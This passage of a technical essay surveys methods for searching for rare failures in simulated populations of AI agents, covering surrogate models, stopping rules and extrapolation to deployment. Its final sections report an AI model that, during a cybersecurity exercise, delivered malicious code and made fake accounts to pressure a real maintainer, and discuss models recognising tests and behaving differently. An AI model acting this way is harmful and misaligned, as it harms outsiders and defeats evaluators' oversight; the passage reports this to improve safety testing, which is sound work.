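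Another approach is to have a program choose the tools and a language model write a scenario around them. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first has a model list what each of 914 tools needs and what it does. It links two tools if the first can supply something the second needs, then picks chains of linked tools at random. A language model writes an innocent request around each chain. Of 1,000 scenarios, 192 led an agent to cause harm, compared with 105 for an earlier method in which a language model chose the chain. The scenarios also used three times as many tools. But the chains were longer as well, so their variety may not explain the whole difference. The system tests one agent at a time.

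A search can use many tools or fill many cells and still find few causes, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. In the purchasing grid, an insolvency and a recall would fill separate cells even if agents misread both letters in the same way. A single broad category can also contain many causes. The ProbeAgent researchers sorted 961 failures into eight standard categories, and the category for incomplete work held 264 failures that came from 163 of the researchers' own narrower groups.

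### Putting a probability on a story

A scenario written by a language model comes without a probability, and its detail can make it seem more likely than it is. The tester should estimate the probability with a separate disturbance model, based on records where possible, rather than ask the language model for it.

Suppose the purchasing agents use 50 suppliers, and each has a 1% chance of insolvency per year. That makes one insolvency every two years. If one letter in ten is as misleading as the one in the scenario, one supplier in five has customers who are as closely connected, and 30% of such cases end in a cascade, the yearly rate is

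0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.003

This is one cascade in about 330 years, compared with one every 100 days from the causes considered earlier, so an engineer might reasonably ignore it.

But the cascade may not need an insolvency. If 500 supplier letters a year about recalls, discontinued goods and similar matters have the same effect, the rate becomes 500 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or three cascades a year. The estimate should therefore use the probability of the condition behind the failure, and sibling scenarios can show how widely that condition applies.

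### Separating the writer from the judge

If one model writes the scenario, acts in it and judges the outcome, its mistakes can go unnoticed at every stage. Jia and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to write scenarios, build the simulated tools, play the demanding user and serve as the main judge. They reduced the risk by having another company's model check the drafts and having three other models and human reviewers check the verdicts.

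Zhang and colleagues measured how much these choices matter by testing one model, Kimi K2.6, with every pairing of seven test writers and seven judges. Its measured failure rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%. The choice of writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation, the choice of judge for 5.6%, and the particular pairing for the remaining fifth or so. For example, with GPT-5.5 writing the tests, the rate was 77.0% when Gemini judged and 27.7% when Claude did. Part of that gap may come from the search, because each verdict influences the next test.

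Adding judges helps only if the tester decides how to combine their verdicts. Jung and colleagues counted a scenario as harmful only when two judges agreed that it was. Counting every scenario that either judge called harmful would have raised the rate of harmful scenarios by 15 to 30 percentage points. For the purchasing agents, the tester needs a judge only for questions of meaning, such as whether the liquidator's letter was true.

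### Testing the generator

A simpler search might have found as many failures as the language model did, so a long list of failures doesn't show that the model helped. A fair comparison gives every method the same amount of compute. In a population test, simulation uses nearly all of it. Jung and colleagues needed 22 model calls to prepare a scenario, and the method that used the most calls in their comparison needed 103. One run of the purchasing example takes 10,000 calls, so methods that use the same number of runs need nearly the same amount of compute.

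The tester should then count confirmed causes instead of alarms. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) compares two ways of using language models to write variations on 30 known failures of automated-driving software. Each method wrote 180 scenarios. The structured method triggered 94 failures, 65 of which had the same root cause as the original failure. Plain prompting triggered 87, 53 of which had the same root cause. If the samples were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as 65 to 53 more than one time in six. *STELLAR* (2026), which compares guided with random search, pools the failures from all methods before sorting them into clusters, so the same definition of a distinct failure applies to every method.

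For the purchasing agents, each method might get a budget of 600 runs, or $6,000. Plain random simulation would find 0.006 cascades on average, so beating it proves little. Evolutionary search over tool failures would be a stronger baseline. The tester should also try random combinations of the events that the language model wrote. If these do as well as the full generator, the model's list of events is useful, but its choices among them add nothing. The tester would rerun every reported cascade, and someone who doesn't know which method found it would identify the cause. Each search builds on its own early results, so the tester would need to repeat the whole comparison several times.

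None of this reveals failures that every method missed, so the tester can plant some faults deliberately. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) introduces faults into an agent's configuration and scores a set of tests by how many it detects. Because agents behave randomly, a fault counts as detected only if the results from the altered and unaltered versions differ statistically. In the purchasing example, the tester could remove the instruction to check a record's date from 40 agents, then see whether each method's scenarios cause more cascades than before.

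## Searching when each simulation is expensive

Each run of the purchasing example costs about $10, and most runs end harmlessly. A tester can learn more from each run by using past results to predict how untried runs would end. The usual tool is a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator.

A surrogate can't use all 10,000 tool outcomes of a run as input, so the tester must describe each test with a few numbers. For the purchasing agents, these might be the share of tools that fail, the length of the outages and the number of agents that receive a misleading letter. Each combination of values for these numbers is a *setting*. Suppose for now that repeating a setting always gives the same number of affected agents.

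### Choosing the next run

A common choice of surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a standard deviation with every prediction. It assumes that similar settings have similar scores. Before any runs, the tester chooses a mean m and a standard deviation s for the scores, and a kernel, which is a formula for how strongly the scores of two settings correlate. Suppose one run has given a score of y. For another setting, whose score has correlation k with the first, the Gaussian process gives

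predicted score = m + k(y − m)

standard deviation = s√(1 − k²)

Suppose the prior mean m is 10 affected agents, the prior standard deviation s is 30, and the first run affects 60 agents. For a nearby setting, where the correlation k with the first run is 0.9, the prediction is 55 with a standard deviation of 13. For a distant setting, where k is 0.3, it is 25 with a standard deviation of 29. With more runs, the Gaussian process applies the same principle to all of them together, using matrix algebra.

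Bayesian optimisation uses these predictions to choose runs:

1. Simulate a few widely spaced settings.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all the results so far.
3. Choose the next setting with an acquisition rule, a formula for how useful each possible run would be.
4. Simulate that setting, add the result and return to step 2.

Suppose failure means 100 affected agents. The surrogate predicts 60 for setting A, with a standard deviation of 5, and 45 for setting B, with a standard deviation of 25. B is the better test, even though its prediction is further from 100. B fails if the result is at least 2.2 standard deviations above the prediction, which has a probability of about 1.4%. For A, the result would have to be eight standard deviations above, which has a probability of practically zero. Even if B turns out harmless, running it reduces the uncertainty about nearby settings.

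### Different rules for different aims

The best next run also depends on what the tester wants to know. In this example, the last column gives the probability that each setting occurs in real use.

| Setting | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Chance of failure | Probability in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 45 | 25 | 1.4% | 0.1 |
| C | 97 | 5 | 27% | 10^-4 |
| D | 140 | 10 | over 99.99% | 10^-6 |

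A tester looking for the worst case should run D. The upper confidence bound, a standard rule for this aim, adds a multiple of the standard deviation to each prediction. With a multiple of 1, D scores 150, C 102 and B 70.

To map the boundary between safe and failing settings, the tester should run C, because the surrogate's prediction of whether C fails is the least certain. Running D would add little information, since it almost certainly fails.

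To estimate the total probability of failure, the tester should run B. The surrogate classifies B as safe and has a 1.4% chance of being wrong. A mistake would change the total by 0.1, so the expected error is 0.0014, about 50 times larger than for C.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) combines three rules for choosing which settings to simulate in order to estimate this total. Each round runs one setting that is both uncertain and likely in use, one near the predicted boundary, and one drawn at random from the settings that the surrogate predicts may fail. The method favours likely settings at first, but the first two rules gradually drop this preference. Finally, the method adds up the probabilities of all the settings that the surrogate predicts will fail.

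They tested it on a neural network that detects runways in camera images, varying the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. Of 999 simulated images, 571 caused a missed detection, compared with about six expected from random sampling. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10^-3, and it stabilized after just over 400 images. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 17,000 images for a 10% relative error. The true probability is unknown, so this stability doesn't show that the estimate was correct.

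Tests with known answers show what each rule contributes. On a problem with two separate failure regions and 90 runs per search, the boundary rule alone gave an estimate that was off by 94%. Exploration alone was off by 4.4% and all three rules together by 3.6%, a small difference over five repeats. But 30% of the runs failed with the combination, compared with only 4% with exploration alone, so the combination gives engineers many more failures to study.

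### Surrogates of economies and epidemics

Economists and epidemiologists have long used agent-based models, in which many simple programs interact. Of the well-studied systems, these are the most similar to an AI agent ecosystem. *Agent-Based Model Calibration using Machine Learning Surrogates* (Lamperti, Roventini and Sani, 2017) looked for settings that made two economic models behave like real economies. Fewer than 1% of the settings did, so the task resembles a search for failures, though not for very rare ones.

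They varied ten parameters in a model of asset prices and five in a model of economic growth, with 250 to 2,500 training runs. They used boosted decision trees instead of a Gaussian process. This method adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Trees can represent abrupt changes, while Gaussian processes usually assume smooth ones.

With 2,500 runs of the asset-price model, the surrogate found about 75% of the matching settings when each run returned only a yes or no, and almost 95% when each run returned a number. This is further evidence that a failure score helps the search. The surrogate's predictions were 500 times faster than simulation for the first model and 3,750 times faster for the second.

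These figures leave out the training runs. If a tester wanted results for 10,000 settings of the asset-price model, 2,500 training runs plus the predictions would take about a quarter of the time needed to simulate all 10,000. For a million settings, the same surrogate would be over 200 times faster. A surrogate therefore saves the most time when the tester has many questions about one unchanged system.

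A search that relies only on its surrogate can settle on a setting that looks good because the surrogate is wrong. Habtemariam and Lee (2026), in *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models*, guard against this by simulating the most promising half of the candidates in every round and retraining the surrogate on the results. In tests on versions of the same two models, this reduced the number of settings to simulate from 2,500 to 1,275, and the best combinations of methods took 32% and 61% less time than the best search without a surrogate. On average, the surrogates did not significantly improve accuracy, and on the asset-price model the two simplest ones sometimes made it worse. These savings are much smaller than the 500-fold speedup, but they account for the time spent checking the surrogate's predictions.

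Hospitals need forecasts quickly during an epidemic, so *MEmilio* (2026), a software package for simulating epidemics, includes neural-network surrogates. Murgai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *ABM-UDE*, built a surrogate that produces a 90-day forecast in 20 to 35 seconds. They compare this with a reference run of about 100 processor-hours, but they cite that figure for a different simulator from the one they trained on. They also tested only one outbreak scenario.

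The larger problem for a failure search is that their surrogate learns from the average of many runs. An average works for planning hospital beds, but it hides a cascade that happens in one run in 100,000.

### From a coarse simulator to a detailed one

A surrogate can also be a simpler simulator. The tester finds failures in the coarse version, where runs are cheap, and then looks for similar ones in the detailed version. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, do this with the backward algorithm, which trains a neural network from a single example:

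1. Run AST in the coarse simulator until it finds a failure.
2. Repeat the same disturbances in the detailed simulator, and start training ten steps before the end.
3. When the network finds a failure from there, move the starting point four steps earlier.
4. Continue until the network can cause a failure from the beginning of the run.

Each stage is fairly easy because the network has already learned how to finish the run. The network may also depart from the example, which helps when the original disturbances almost cause a failure in the detailed simulator. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a failure, the method rejects the example as a product of the coarse simulator's errors.

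The test scenario was a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The table shows the number of simulator steps before the first failure. The network could start untrained or with its training from the coarse simulator.

| Simplification in the coarse simulator | Detailed steps: direct AST | Detailed steps: untrained network | Detailed steps: network from coarse search | Coarse steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
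| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Rounded numbers | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No filter for sensor noise | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| Much simpler perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

The method needed 5% to 44% as many detailed steps as direct AST, and the failures it found were at least as likely. But the coarse steps also take time, so in the third case, even with the trained network, the method saves time overall only if a coarse step takes less than about 38% as long as a detailed one. Keeping the trained network also sometimes prevented the search from finding any failure, so the researchers recommend restarting with an untrained network if that happens.

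They then tried DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator from the chipmaker Nvidia. After 265,450 coarse steps, the method needed 4,060 detailed steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, 44,800 steps would take more than four days, although they did not run a direct search for comparison.

This approach can miss failures that have no counterpart in the coarse simulator. Koren and colleagues consider this acceptable when the aim is to find one likely and instructive failure, but warn that it could seriously underestimate the total probability of failure.

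### Standing in for 200 agents

Direct AST on 200 language-model agents would cost $20,000 per starting situation, so a tester could first search a cheaper simulation with a smaller language model, fewer agents, or simple programs that imitate the agents. If that search found a cascade, the backward algorithm could carry it over to the full population, starting from states saved late in the run. This approach is an untested extension of work on one car and one pedestrian.

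A smaller model may misread messages that the full model would understand, producing cascades that would never occur in the real system. These false cascades waste some runs, but they can be identified in the full simulation. Missing a real cascade is worse, and this could happen if larger models share more of their mistakes than smaller ones do, as the leaderboard study of correlated errors suggests.

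Simulating fewer agents can hide a failure completely. Suppose each agent affected by an outage passes a false record to each other agent with probability 0.01. Among 200 agents, each affected agent passes the record to about two others, so the number affected can double repeatedly, and a record that keeps spreading reaches about 160 agents. Among 20 agents, each passes it to 0.2 others on average, and the record stops spreading after reaching one or two. No number of runs with 20 agents would show a large cascade, because the record can spread widely only above about 100 agents, where each affected agent passes it to more than one other on average.

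The tester can still detect the danger by measuring how spread changes with population size. With 20, 50 and 100 agents, each affected agent would pass the record to an average of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 others. This trend puts 200 agents beyond the tipping point, even though none of the smaller populations had a major cascade. The extrapolation fails if agents don't contact more others as the population grows.

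Experiments confirm that group size can change the outcome. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that earn points by choosing the same word as a partner. For one pair of words, single Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more favoured the other. Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words, every group that agreed chose the same word. A small group can therefore also reach an outcome that a large one never would.

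In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the relationship between the majority's opinion and an agent's next choice had the same form in groups of 20 to 500. The majority's influence tended to be at least as strong in larger groups as in smaller ones, so results from small groups may understate the risk.

Flint and colleagues could simulate such large groups because they replaced each agent with a table of the model's probabilities of choosing each word given each possible memory. The results closely matched those from live models. This works with two words and a short memory, but purchasing agents with long conversation histories have too many possible memories to list.

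*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) instead fits a formula with 2 to 12 parameters to a few hundred or a few thousand decisions by a language model. If all agents react to the same population-wide figure, such as the inflation rate, the error in the simulated average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. If agents react only to their neighbours or their own community, the error stops shrinking and may grow. Purchasing agents that copy records from their contacts react locally in this way, so an average agent based on such a formula would be a poor substitute for them.

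### Where surrogates go wrong

A Gaussian process models sudden transitions poorly. In the formula above, the standard deviation depends on how close the past runs are, but not on their scores. If 50 harmless runs surround a small region where cascades occur, the surrogate may predict five affected agents there with a standard deviation of two. The predicted probability of failure there will then be close to zero, and the search will sample elsewhere.

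One remedy is to separate the two kinds of behaviour. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) describes a method that classifies settings by outcome, such as extinction or survival, and then fits a separate surrogate to each class. *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* (2026) uses a decision tree to locate thresholds in an ecological model. A surrogate in *Deep Learning Surrogates for Emulating Stochastic Climate Tipping Dynamics* (2026) reproduces the distribution of times at which random transitions occur and runs 465 times faster than the original model.

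All of these need training data from both sides of the transition. In *Tasks Makyth Models*, Fabiani, Evangelou and colleagues (2023) studied a simulated market of 50,000 traders who imitate each other. A bubble forms once imitation is strong enough. An analysis based on the simulator put the tipping point at an imitation strength of 45.6, while an equation that assumes infinitely many traders put it at 41.9. Two neural networks came much closer to the simulator-based estimate, at 45.3 and 45.8, but they were trained on a million data points. Collecting these was hardest near the transition, where runs can blow up quickly.

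Having many parameters also makes the search harder. Lamperti and colleagues consider Gaussian processes impractical beyond about 20 parameters. The time needed to fit one also grows with the cube of the number of runs, so ten times as many runs take 1,000 times as long. Moss and colleagues could check their surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 points because they had only two parameters. With 20 parameters, even ten values of each would give 10^20 points. Reducing each run to a few numbers avoids this problem, but the surrogate then can't distinguish between runs in which different agents lose their tools.

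If outcomes are random, the same setting can give different results, contrary to the earlier assumption. Suppose setting B affects five agents in 70% of runs and 138 in the other 30%. Its average is about 45, as predicted, but it fails 30% of the time, not 1.4%. The surrogate should therefore predict the share of runs that fail instead of the average score. Twenty runs per setting would cost $200 and measure a 30% share to within about ten percentage points, but they would almost never reveal a failure with a probability of 10^-5. To find failures that rare, the tester would need splitting within each setting.

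Lamperti and colleagues avoided this problem in their main tests by fixing the random seed. When they allowed random outcomes, they ran each of 500 settings 100 times, for a total of 50,000 runs. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) warn that many surrogate studies fail to separate the simulator's randomness from the surrogate's own error. Repeating a setting reduces the error from the simulator's randomness, while trying new settings reduces the surrogate's own error.

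A surrogate can be accurate almost everywhere and still give a poor estimate of the failure probability. In one of Moss and colleagues' test problems, a surrogate trained on an even grid of runs classified 99.3% of settings correctly, but its estimate was off by 58% because its few mistakes were in settings that mattered to the estimate. When the three acquisition rules chose the same number of runs, the surrogate classified 99.98% of settings correctly and the error fell to 0.7%.

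It is safer to use the surrogate to choose the runs but calculate the failure probability from what happens in the simulator. For systems with random outcomes, Moss and colleagues draw settings at random according to their acquisition rules and weight the simulator's results, as in importance sampling. In a test with a failure probability of about 4 × 10^-4, roughly 9% of the chosen runs failed, more than 200 times the ordinary rate.

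## Deciding when to stop, and what finding nothing shows

How much a test shows when it finds no failures depends on how the tester chose the runs. If the tester drew them at random from the disturbance model, the result puts a definite limit on the failure probability. No number of runs chosen by a search gives such a limit.

### Clean random runs

If each run fails with probability p, the chance that N independent runs all end without a failure is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np) when p is small. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/N, and lower when p is larger. A tester who sees no failures in N runs can therefore put p below 3/N with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

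For the 200 purchasing agents, 300,000 runs without a failure would put p below 10^-5, at a cost of $3 million. Running 30,000 without a failure would only put it below 10^-4. A failure with a probability of 10^-5 would not appear in 74% of such batches, because e^(−0.3) is 0.74.

The tester should decide when to stop before seeing any results. Suppose one failure occurs in the 300,000 runs. With one failure, a bound of 10^-5 requires about 474,000 runs in total. Adding the missing 174,000 at that point gives the system a second chance to pass, so the tester can't claim the same confidence. If p is exactly 10^-5, the system passes 7.6% of the time under this policy instead of 5%.

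Repairing the system between batches can cause a larger error. Suppose developers change a prompt after every failed batch, and the tester then starts a new batch of 300,000. If the changes leave p at 10^-5, each batch still has a 5% chance of having no failures. After 14 batches, the chance that at least one had no failures is just over half. A report that mentions only that batch would be misleading.

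The bound also holds only if the disturbance model is accurate and the tester recognises every failure. If a judge misses one failure in five, the upper bound on p after 300,000 clean runs rises to 1.25 × 10^-5.

### Clean searches

The rule of three does not apply to a directed search, because the search's runs are neither independent nor typical of the disturbance model. A search could use all 300,000 runs to refine outages in one group of agents and never test the group where cascades start. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that directed search can show where and how a model fails, but not how probable those failures are.

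A search can also miss failures that are known to exist. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tests the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which repeatedly makes local changes to a text and uses a score to decide which changes to keep. The method never produced the events whose verified probabilities were below about 10^-5. Texts very different from ordinary ones are hard to reach through local changes.

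Repeating a search does provide a bound, but on the search's own success rate. If 100 independent searches with different random seeds all find nothing, the chance that another one would succeed is below 3%, with 95% confidence. That is a good reason to stop using this search, but p could still be high. (The 82 ACAS X searches that returned no collision do not support even this bound for any one starting situation, because each situation had only one search.)

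The tester can also check whether the best failure score was still improving when the budget ran out. If it was, the search stopped too early. If it had levelled off, the search may have been stuck in a local minimum, so a level score does not prove the system safe. Reserving part of the budget for random runs is therefore sensible, because the rule of three does apply to them.

### What coverage measures

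Coverage measures how much of the space of possibilities the tests have reached. Combination coverage is the share of all pairs, triples or larger sets of settings that have occurred together in at least one run. In the purchasing example, 30,000 random runs would include about 95% of all pairs of tool outages but only 3% of all triples.

Some evidence suggests that small combinations matter most. In 2004, Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo found that failures in several kinds of software needed a combination of no more than six conditions. They cautioned that testing all such combinations is enough only if the software does not depend on complex sequences of events, and agents with memories do. Coverage of combinations is also easy to inflate. If half of all tools failed in every round, about 200 runs would probably cover every triple, but that many outages could also keep agents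 from spreading false records.

Another measure is how evenly the tests are spread over the state space. If every possible setting is within a distance d of a tested one, any failure region that contains a ball of radius d also contains a test. If outcomes are not random, finding no failures therefore rules out regions that large, but the tests could still miss smaller ones. The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and there is no natural way to measure distance between agents' memories or messages.

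Counting distinct behaviours doesn't require a distance measure, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. When Sorokin and colleagues added diversity as a search goal, they found more types of failure but fewer failures overall.

High coverage of any kind may only reflect a large number of tests. In 2014, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes examined thousands of test suites for five Java programs. Among suites of the same size, the amount of code a suite covered correlated only weakly to moderately with how well it detected faults. Coverage is therefore more useful for finding what hasn't been tested than for deciding that testing is complete.

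### Estimating the unseen

When a search has found some failures, the number of rare types among them indicates how many types it may have missed. If a tester sorts 1,000 failures into types and 20 types occur only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 20/1,000, or 2%. This is because any of the 1,000 failures could equally well have come last, and the last one would have been of a new type only if its type occurred nowhere else, which is true of 20 of them.

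The estimate does not show how many types are missing. There could be one that accounts for 2% of failures, or 200 that account for 0.01% each. The 2% is a share of failures, not runs, so if the failure probability is 10^-5 per run, the unseen types have a combined probability of about 2 × 10^-7 per run.

All this assumes that the failures are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An adaptive search breaks this assumption, because it uses each failure to look for the next. If it finds 20 types and then produces 50 variations of each, no type occurs only once. The estimate is then zero, however many types the search has missed. A search that avoids repeating itself has the opposite problem. It may find every type exactly once, and the estimate will be 100% although nothing is left to find. (The estimate that Random Chemistry had found 57% of the Polish grid's trigger triples also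 relies on repeats, so it is vulnerable to uneven sampling.)

The definition of a type matters too, because broad categories merge separate causes and so leave fewer types that occur only once.

The tester can restore independence by running many separate searches and counting only the first failure from each. Suppose 100 searches of a small ecosystem, at $400 each, find four failure types that occur only once. The chance that another search will find a new type is then about 4%, so finding one would cost roughly $10,000 on average. The tester can stop when this expected cost exceeds what a new type is worth. The estimate covers only the types that this kind of search can find, and it depends on how often the search finds each one.

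### Planting known failures

If a search for failures has found none, there are no types of failure to count. The tester can instead plant failures in the system and measure how many the search detects.

Suppose the tester believes there is a 30% chance that the system contains a certain kind of failure, and that the search detects such failures 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, either no failure exists, which has a probability of 0.7, or one exists and the search missed it, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The chance that a failure exists is now

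0.06/(0.06 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

With a detection rate of only 10%, it would have fallen just to 28%.

The detection rate is uncertain. If the search finds 16 of 20 planted failures, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 56% to 94%, which gives a final probability between 16% and 2%. A second clean search lowers the 8% to under 2% if it has an independent 80% chance of finding a failure that the first one missed. But if the search always finds the same four-fifths of possible failures and never finds the others, repeating it adds no information. Running the search several times on each planted failure would show whether its misses are random or consistent.

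The larger uncertainty is whether planted failures resemble real ones. In 2014, René Just and colleagues compared 357 real faults in Java programs with artificial faults made by small changes to the code. For 73% of the real faults, tests that detected the real fault also detected related artificial ones. That is a fairly good match, but more than a quarter of the real faults had no such link, and a cascade among agents may have no faulty line of code to imitate.

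A tester can make the planted failures more like real ones by reintroducing failures from earlier versions and by asking someone outside the search team to plant others. The planted failures should also vary in difficulty. Suppose a search finds all ten failures that need one outage, seven of ten that need two, and one of ten that need three. Its overall rate is 60%, but it misses nearly all the cascades that need three outages.

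### Discoveries that disappear

A search can also report weaknesses that do not exist, because chance makes some settings look dangerous. Repeated runs don't prevent this if the tester uses the same runs to pick a setting and to measure it. If 1,000 settings each lead to a cascade 1% of the time, and the tester runs each one 20 times, about one setting will cascade in at least 15% of its runs.

Choosing the best design from test results creates the same bias. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, guard against it by splitting the tasks into a discovery half and a confirmation half. They use the discovery half to choose the best workflow and to look for types of task on which its advantage shrinks. They then fix the workflow and the task types and test them on the confirmation half. They define task types using only facts known before the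 agent starts, such as the length of the goal or the tools required.

The researchers tested this on 80 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to help simulated users. With the model Qwen3-8B, adding a planning and checking step raised the success rate on the discovery half by 3.75 percentage points, or only three more successes in 80 runs, and the gain on the confirmation half was zero. With another model, a different workflow did best on the discovery half, but its gain of 2.5 points on the confirmation half was too small to confirm. None of the ten planned claims was confirmed for either model. Most of the supposedly difficult task types changed so much when the researchers resampled the data that they drew no conclusion from them.

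These results do not show that the workflows are equally good, because 40 tasks are too few to detect moderate differences. Xu and colleagues measured the method's sensitivity by planting a weakness in simulated data. Even with 200 independent groups of results, the full procedure detected it only 64.6% of the time. Holding back data for confirmation prevents many false discoveries but makes real ones easier to miss. The search picked out the right weakness in 92.1% of trials, but the confirmation step missed about 30% of those.

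### From a test to a deployment

A deployed system may handle millions of times as many inputs as its developer tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the worst of those inputs from a test in which nothing went wrong. For each test query, they measure the probability q that the model responds in the unwanted way, and convert it to a score:

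ψ = −log(−log q)

One method is to take the ten highest scores, plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, fit a straight line to the points, and extend it.

Suppose that one query in 100 scores at least −2 (q = 0.0006) and one in 1,000 scores at least −1.5 (q = 0.011). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then adds 0.5 to the highest score, so the line predicts a highest score of −0.5 (q = 0.19) among 100,000 queries. If the worst of 1,000 test queries fails about 1% of the time, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 deployed queries is therefore a 19% failure rate.

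Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among up to 90,000, mostly for requests about dangerous substances. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some predictions were very far off. The researchers drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, but real attackers adapt and users find new purposes for a model.

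Later tests have been less encouraging. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic, predicting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the typical prediction was too low at some deployment sizes for each of the eleven models. At each model's worst deployment size, it was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend with model size.

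The method assumes that the highest scores continue in a straight line and that the test includes the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures in use. If one prompt in 300 is a specially optimised attack, a random test of 44 prompts will contain none about 86% of the time, but a deployment of 900 prompts will contain at least one about 95% of the time. A line through the ordinary prompts' scores can't predict how the model responds to that attack.

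When Schwarzer and Niekum predicted other quantities, such as response length, the method usually overestimated the maximum instead, apparently because those scores level off near an upper limit. A fixed safety margin would therefore be too small in some cases and unnecessary in others. They propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to predict. This reduced the squared error about 60-fold in an artificial password game. On the toxic prompts, their first attempt produced models that answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version avoided this and reduced the squared error about threefold.

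Small samples can also give a false impression of how quickly extreme scores become rarer. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared the toxicity of one model's output with and without noise in its inputs. With 2,000 prompts, a standard measure of how quickly extreme toxicity scores become rarer differed by 0.28 between the two conditions, and the data passed the usual check of fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.

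All of these tests concern single models. For the purchasing agents, a tester might measure how often each of 1,000 supplier letters leads to a cascade and extrapolate to 100,000 letters. Running each letter 20 times would cost $200,000 and still could not reliably distinguish a letter with a 1% cascade rate from one that never causes a cascade. The extrapolation would also fail if agents were added or changed.

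### When agents notice the test

Collision avoidance software behaves the same way in a simulator as in an aircraft, given the same inputs, but a language model may behave differently in a test because it can detect signs that it is being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, encountered this problem while investigating one of its own tests. During a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The model described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026).

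In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* how eight models behaved in 100 similar simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
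| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

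Neither zero result is good evidence of safety. GPT-5.5 might attack in a situation with fewer obstacles. Claude Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to recognise that the scenario was a test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the drop from 60% came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

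A belief that the surroundings are simulated can have the opposite effect, since a model may do things in a simulation that it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate of 32% may be higher than it would be in reality. But this belief does not explain every attack. In a replay of the original incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. Asking agents what they would do therefore cannot replace running them.

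Refusals can also make a clean result less informative. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, an earlier study by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to take part. A run that ends in a refusal does not show what the model would have done if it had accepted the work.

Test awareness weakens the rule of three as well. Suppose agents recognise 95% of simulated runs as tests and never misbehave in those. If recognition is unrelated to the conditions that cause failure, only 15,000 of 300,000 clean runs count as evidence, and the bound rises from 10^-5 to 2 × 10^-4. Recognition is more likely in a large population. If each of 200 agents independently has a 1% chance of noticing the test and telling the others, at least one does so in 87% of runs.

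Testers can make simulated tools more realistic and report separately on runs in which no agent mentions a test. But agents may notice a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when researchers questioned it afterward, it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time.

### A checklist for reporting a clean search

The entries on the right are invented for the purchasing agents.

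| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The system and its version | 200 agents, with the exact models, prompts and tools; any update requires new tests |
| The failure event and how the tester detected it | At least 100 agents act on one false record in the same round, according to the simulator's records |
| What the search could change | Tool outages and supplier letters, but not the agents' instructions |
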